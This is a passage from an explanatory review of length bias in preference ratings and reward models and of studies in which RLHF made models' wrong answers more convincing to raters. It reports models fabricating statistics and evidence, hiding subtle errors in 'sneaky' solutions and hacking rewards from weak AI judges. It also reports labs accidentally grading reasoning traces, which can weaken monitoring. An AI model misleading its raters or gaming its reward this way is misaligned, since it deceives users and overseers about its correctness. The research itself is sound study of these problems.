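If the length measure has a standard deviation of one, as is usual after normalising, the coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of comparisons against an equally good one. That extra length would raise the wrong answer's win rate in the worked example from 38% to 44%, not to 57%. A typical difference in length therefore makes a wrong answer more likely to win, but it still loses more often than it wins.

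Large differences in length go with much larger effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes that people cast during ordinary chats with AI models. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (Users could also call both answers good or both bad.) These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect better models writing more.

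Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

### Length bias in current reward models

Reward models can now differ from raters by penalising length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where a writer can shorten or pad a solution without making it wrong. The padded correct solutions averaged 477 words. The paper reports that an older reward model, DeBERTa, rewarded wordiness, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise it. Training on an overcorrected reward model could favour a short wrong answer over a long right one.

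Reward models may behave differently on open-ended questions than on mathematics, where correctness is unusually clear. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set, drawn from 140,000 Arena conversations, with cases where the voter's preference goes against what length or formatting would predict. A reward model that relied on length would do badly on these cases even if it predicted most ordinary votes well. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as well as length.

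*From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant bias towards particular formats. Careful raters may therefore not fully protect a reward model if a small part of the data consistently rewards the same feature.

Arena now trains a reward model on millions of votes and uses it to rank new models before enough people have voted. For models released after April 2026, the reward model's rankings correlated at over 0.98 with those from live votes. This shows that a reward model can reproduce voters' overall preferences between models, but not that voters prefer correct answers.

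Developers also have a commercial reason to please LMArena's voters. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference". That version fell in the rankings once Chen, Chiang and colleagues corrected for style and tone.

### Separating length from quality

A correlation between length and preference does not prove bias, because a longer answer may be better. It can cover an exception, show the working or answer a part of the question that a shorter one ignores. LMSYS gives the example of a chain-of-thought explanation, which could make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

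Leaderboards try to separate the two by estimating γ from all the votes and subtracting its contribution from each model's score. But the votes contain no independent measure of quality, so γ also includes any improvement that usually comes with length. Suppose a given amount of extra text improves answers by 0.5 on average, and raters add an unwarranted 0.3 for length. The regression then estimates a length effect of 0.8. After the correction, a fuller answer that is better by 0.5 has an advantage of 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0 over the incomplete one.

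*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an automated judge. The corrected results agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that the automated judge favoured length more than people did. The better agreement does not show that the correction removed only bias, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured length too.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped applying its style correction to search results by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added corrections for two further biases in a new set of votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

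During training, developers can instead lower the reward for long answers. Singhal and colleagues tried this formula:

adjusted reward = R + (1 − length/N) × s

N is the maximum desired answer length, and s is the typical spread of the rewards. An answer of length N gets no bonus, while one half as long gains half of s. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this bonus did not increase the reward. On RLCD, it produced answers that averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 from standard training, but they won 44% of comparisons with the standard answers.

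The researchers also balanced the data by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. The results differed widely:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing the preference data by length produced a reward model that was barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length. Balancing worked well on Stack, where training with the new reward model produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from standard training 57% of the time.

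A reward model can become less accurate without becoming worse, because "accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded preferences. If raters are biased towards length, a model without that bias should agree with them less often. To tell whether a correction has removed bias or useful information, researchers need cases where they know the longer answer is better.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes tests by Bu and colleagues of two methods, balanced data and reward models with separate scores for quality and length. Both weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains that ODIN, a method with separate scores, discards the length score before training the language model. It is difficult to make sure that the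 remaining score still accounts for useful detail.

*Reward Bias Substitution* adds that removing one bias can lead a model to exploit another during training. For example, a model that can no longer gain reward by writing more might gain it by agreeing with the user. Averaging several reward models does not fully solve this, because they often share the same errors.

### Preferring an answer and accepting it

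Even a perfect estimate of length bias would not show how often raters accept wrong answers. A rater might prefer the longer of two wrong answers without believing either, or the longer of two right answers because it is more useful.

How often raters choose the longer answer doesn't show how often they prefer a wrong answer to a right one, unless there is also a record of which answers were right. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 570 of 1,000 comparisons. In 800 of these, both answers are right. In the other 200, one is right and one is wrong, and the right answer is longer in half of them. The raters might choose the longer answer in 470 of the 800 and the right answer in all of the 200. Or they might choose the longer answer in 400 of the 800 and in 170 of the 200. Since the longer answer is right in only 100 of those 200, they would have chosen a wrong answer over a right one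 at least 70 times.

A related limit of the Bradley–Terry model is that no particular score marks the point at which a rater would accept an answer as correct. The model predicts choices from the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Steyvers and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance by asking participants for the probability that an answer was right, but those participants did not choose between answers.

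The main fields in Arena's 140,000-conversation dataset include the vote, the full conversations, their lengths and the type of question, but not whether either answer was correct. Voters can mark both answers as bad, but they might do so because of tone or formatting. About 7% of recent prompts were mathematical, so researchers could grade many of those answers. That would show how often voters preferred a longer wrong answer to a shorter right one, but not whether training on the votes made wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested for this effect by having people judge the correctness of a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback.

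## Training experiments that measured whether raters were misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiments used reading questions and programming problems with known answers.

### Wrong answers before and after training

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five freelancers saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, enough time to read about a fifth of the passage at normal speed. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases they wrote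 themselves.

The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, against stand-ins for human ratings. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with raters' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

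| | Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated wrong-answer acceptance only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase. A few gullible raters cannot explain it either, because 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained. The increase in mistakes was significant in all three settings, but only just in the programming setting (p = .049), which had ten raters.

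Adding an explanation usually makes people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, but in these experiments nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. The split can be estimated because approving a wrong output adds a mistake, while approving a right one removes a mistake. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, raters approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 outputs and no more right ones. On the same assumption, raters in the reading task approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one with the Arena reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones with the other reward. Training therefore made people worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve them.

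The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both times. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### Whether the arguments became longer

Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. Some switched from supporting one option to supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their logical errors were subtler, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. One argument about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, and a rater agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

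The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. In one case, the rater caught only the original model's error, even though its program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read, so raters depended more on their own tests.

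Wen and colleagues do not compare the length of the arguments or the number of reasons in them in their main analysis. Both increased in some of the published examples. The original argument about open access has about 90 words, and the trained model's has roughly twice as many. In an example about whether a story's characters are robots or aliens, the original argument relies on one quotation, and the trained model's adds that the characters come from another solar system, breathe different air and have different bodies. But the researchers chose these examples to show more convincing evidence, so readers can infer little from them about the average argument.

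Length could explain part of the effect in the reading task, especially with the Arena reward, since Arena's voters favour longer answers. It is a less likely explanation for the programs, because raters saw them without supporting arguments and the training setup limited them to 384 tokens. Researchers could test length's role in the reading task by comparing how often raters accepted wrong arguments of similar length from before and after training.

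Another experiment suggests that flaws in the reward caused much of the effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only truly correct outputs, accuracy improved and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, this training did not improve the arguments, and raters often found them unconvincing and answered "not sure". The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so the lower acceptance does not mean that raters identified the errors.

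### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that the reading model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

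The original researchers told their critics that these limits were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. But their paper does not mention the limits and presents the setup as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the Arena reward: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the incomplete passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

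This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary human feedback training has such a large effect. It does not show that the effect disappears, because Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. For example, if half of a model's answers are wrong and raters accept 46.7% of those, they accept about 23 errors per 100 answers. If training reduces wrong answers to 28% but raises their acceptance to 70.2%, raters accept about 20 errors per 100 answers, slightly fewer than before.

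The programming result has a related problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the 384-token limit may have favoured dense programs. Some of the loss of readability could therefore come from the limit rather than from what the model learned from the raters' habits.

Two papers from 2026 support the general concern but do not replace the human study. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models playing the prosecutor in historical trials, with a fixed set of evidence for each case. Rewarding them only for changing the juror's belief made several misleading strategies much more common, including fabricating evidence. Raters, however, usually try to reward good answers rather than persuasion. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the result of Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier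 finding. It points out that a fake citation is rewarded like a real one unless someone checks it, and that training on preferences skips this laborious step.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback, but they doubt how far it happens with paid raters. In the best-known case of a model becoming too agreeable, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Flattery differs from arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, though both can win approval.

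### Training for correct answers alone

If a program checks the answers, raters' mistakes cannot affect the reward, but people may still find the outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply when the solutions reached the maximum length.

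In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution from a model at different stages of training. Half of the solutions were correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training, making nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less trained ones.

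Length probably caused some of these errors directly, since most people can read only about 180 words in 45 seconds. The scoring may explain others. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but a program labelled each solution as right or wrong by its final answer. Rejecting an unreadable solution that ended in the right number was therefore reasonable, but it counted as an error. The main results give overall accuracy, which does not show whether people accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones.

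Wen and colleagues saw much less harm when they rewarded only correct outputs, and raters of programs became better calibrated. One possible reason is that in the reading task, their model stated its answer before arguing for it, so the argument could not help it get the answer right. The mathematics model, by contrast, worked out its answer in the solution it wrote, so training could favour any text that helped it reach the answer, however hard that text was to read.

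Training for correctness does not always make the text longer. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model stopped writing reasoning partway through the training and another shortened its traces. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewarding only correctness lowered readability by an average of 2.1 points, on a scale where most models scored over 90. An AI model gave those scores, so they are not directly comparable with the contractors' errors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, with some relying on AI judges and others on people.

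### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions easy to check by adding a much smaller model, called the verifier. In the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power. Training took place in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether solutions were right.
2. The larger model practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned more for right solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned more for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
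3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it could learn to recognise tricks that had fooled it.

By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they judged the original model's. The experiment collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. The method improved accuracy in mathematics about half as much as rewarding correctness alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

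In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. The original model's solution has about 20 words. The solution has about 90 words after one round of training and about 70 after five, because the trained model states each quantity before using it. If this example is typical, people can check solutions just as well when they are three or four times as long, provided the extra words spell out the steps. Extra words from solving the same problem several ways seem to make checking harder.

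The sneaky solutions to the same problem show how errors can become less obvious. An early one gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then multiplies by five to get 75. All the arithmetic in the later one is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

In a pilot study, contractors became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. But the pilot had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The pilot also tested a model rewarded only by the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary human feedback training. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly across rounds for this model. This is weak evidence against the effect Wen and colleagues found, because the pilot was flawed and the researchers kept retraining the verifier on known answers.

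Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss of accuracy by using one model, the "solver", to find the answer and another, the "translator", to rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, in a form that a verifier can check. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training.

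Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. The translator in effect writes post-hoc explanations, and about 43% of the answers it explained were wrong. The reward discourages very convincing translations of wrong answers, but only a human study could show whether readers notice the remaining errors.

### Which text the graders see

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study read an argument written for them, while the contractors in Kirchner and colleagues' study read the model's step-by-step working. The second study is closer to current training if graders see reasoning traces; otherwise, the first is closer.

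Labs have published more about what AI graders see than about what human raters see. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which the AI judge saw the visible response but not the reasoning trace. OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that its policy is to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning. It expects that enough pressure on the traces would make them less useful for monitoring a model.

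Labs have not always maintained this separation. OpenAI found that AI graders had access to traces during some training of recent models, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear reduction in how well the traces could be monitored. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second such incident at the company.

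Some researchers reward reasoning traces on purpose. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o compares preferred and rejected answers and writes a checklist of what a good answer should consider. Training then rewards traces that cover the items on the checklist. Preferences about answers can therefore affect traces that no human rater has read.

The labs' statements about AI graders make it likely, but not certain, that human raters also see only the final response. If so, their ratings mainly encourage persuasive explanations in that response, and experiments on ordinary explanations are more relevant to training than experiments on full traces.

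### Feedback from people, programs and AI judges

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that training on human feedback and training on verifiable rewards can use the same methods and differ only in the reward. The documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not state how much of the companies' training uses each kind of feedback. The 8% figure for Anthropic, which counts only episodes that exposed a trace, does not measure this either.

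Kenton and colleagues think AI feedback could become a dominant method for tasks without known answers, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research. To test its reliability, they used mathematics problems with known answers but hid those answers from the training process. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself, voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The reward was the share of yes votes.

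As training continued, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the AI judge accepted more wrong solutions. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern with human raters. Missing text is a less plausible explanation here, because both the model and the judge had the full question. The experiment used a deliberately weak judge to represent a future in which older models supervise more capable ones.

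Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that argued against each solution, and rewarded it when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward was based on known answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued.

The critic helped only when the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, which the researchers attribute to the judge's bias towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Replacing human raters with AI judges therefore does not remove length bias. The bias made the judge reject right answers because the longer text was the critique.

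### How paid raters differ from study participants

The people who judged outputs in these experiments had different amounts of time and different reasons to be careful.

| Study | Judges | Time per output | Payment for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 3 minutes | $3, or $1.50 if wrong |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 student programmers | 10 minutes | Up to $9, or as little as $1 if wrong |
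| Kirchner and colleagues | 75 OpenAI contractors | 45 seconds | Nothing extra |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 high school graduates | About 2.5 minutes | 25 cents |

The figure for Palod and colleagues is based on an expected 20 minutes for eight problems. The contractors are probably the most similar to ordinary paid raters, because they earned the same whether or not they were right and nobody told them which judgments were correct. However, the experiment limited them to 45 seconds, and raters may have longer in practice.

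Wen and colleagues screened their raters more carefully, starting with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropping those who did badly in training, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. Raters who weren't screened might accept even more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also note that much public feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a judgment.

The pay for judging programs rewarded overconfidence. A rater with a 50% chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. But the payments were the same before and after training, so they do not explain why raters accepted more wrong programs afterward.

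Raters might catch more errors with better tools, such as a search engine, an AI critic or an interface that makes steps easier to trace. The programmers could run code, but the website stopped them from copying it into ChatGPT. Comparing two answers, as many raters do, might also help. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so the rater has a reason to check them.

A reward model also combines judgments from many people, so mistakes that vary between raters partly cancel out, but those that most raters share remain in the reward. The student programmers, for example, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in the pilot and avoided large or complicated inputs. More raters with the same habits would not have caught programs that failed only on those inputs.
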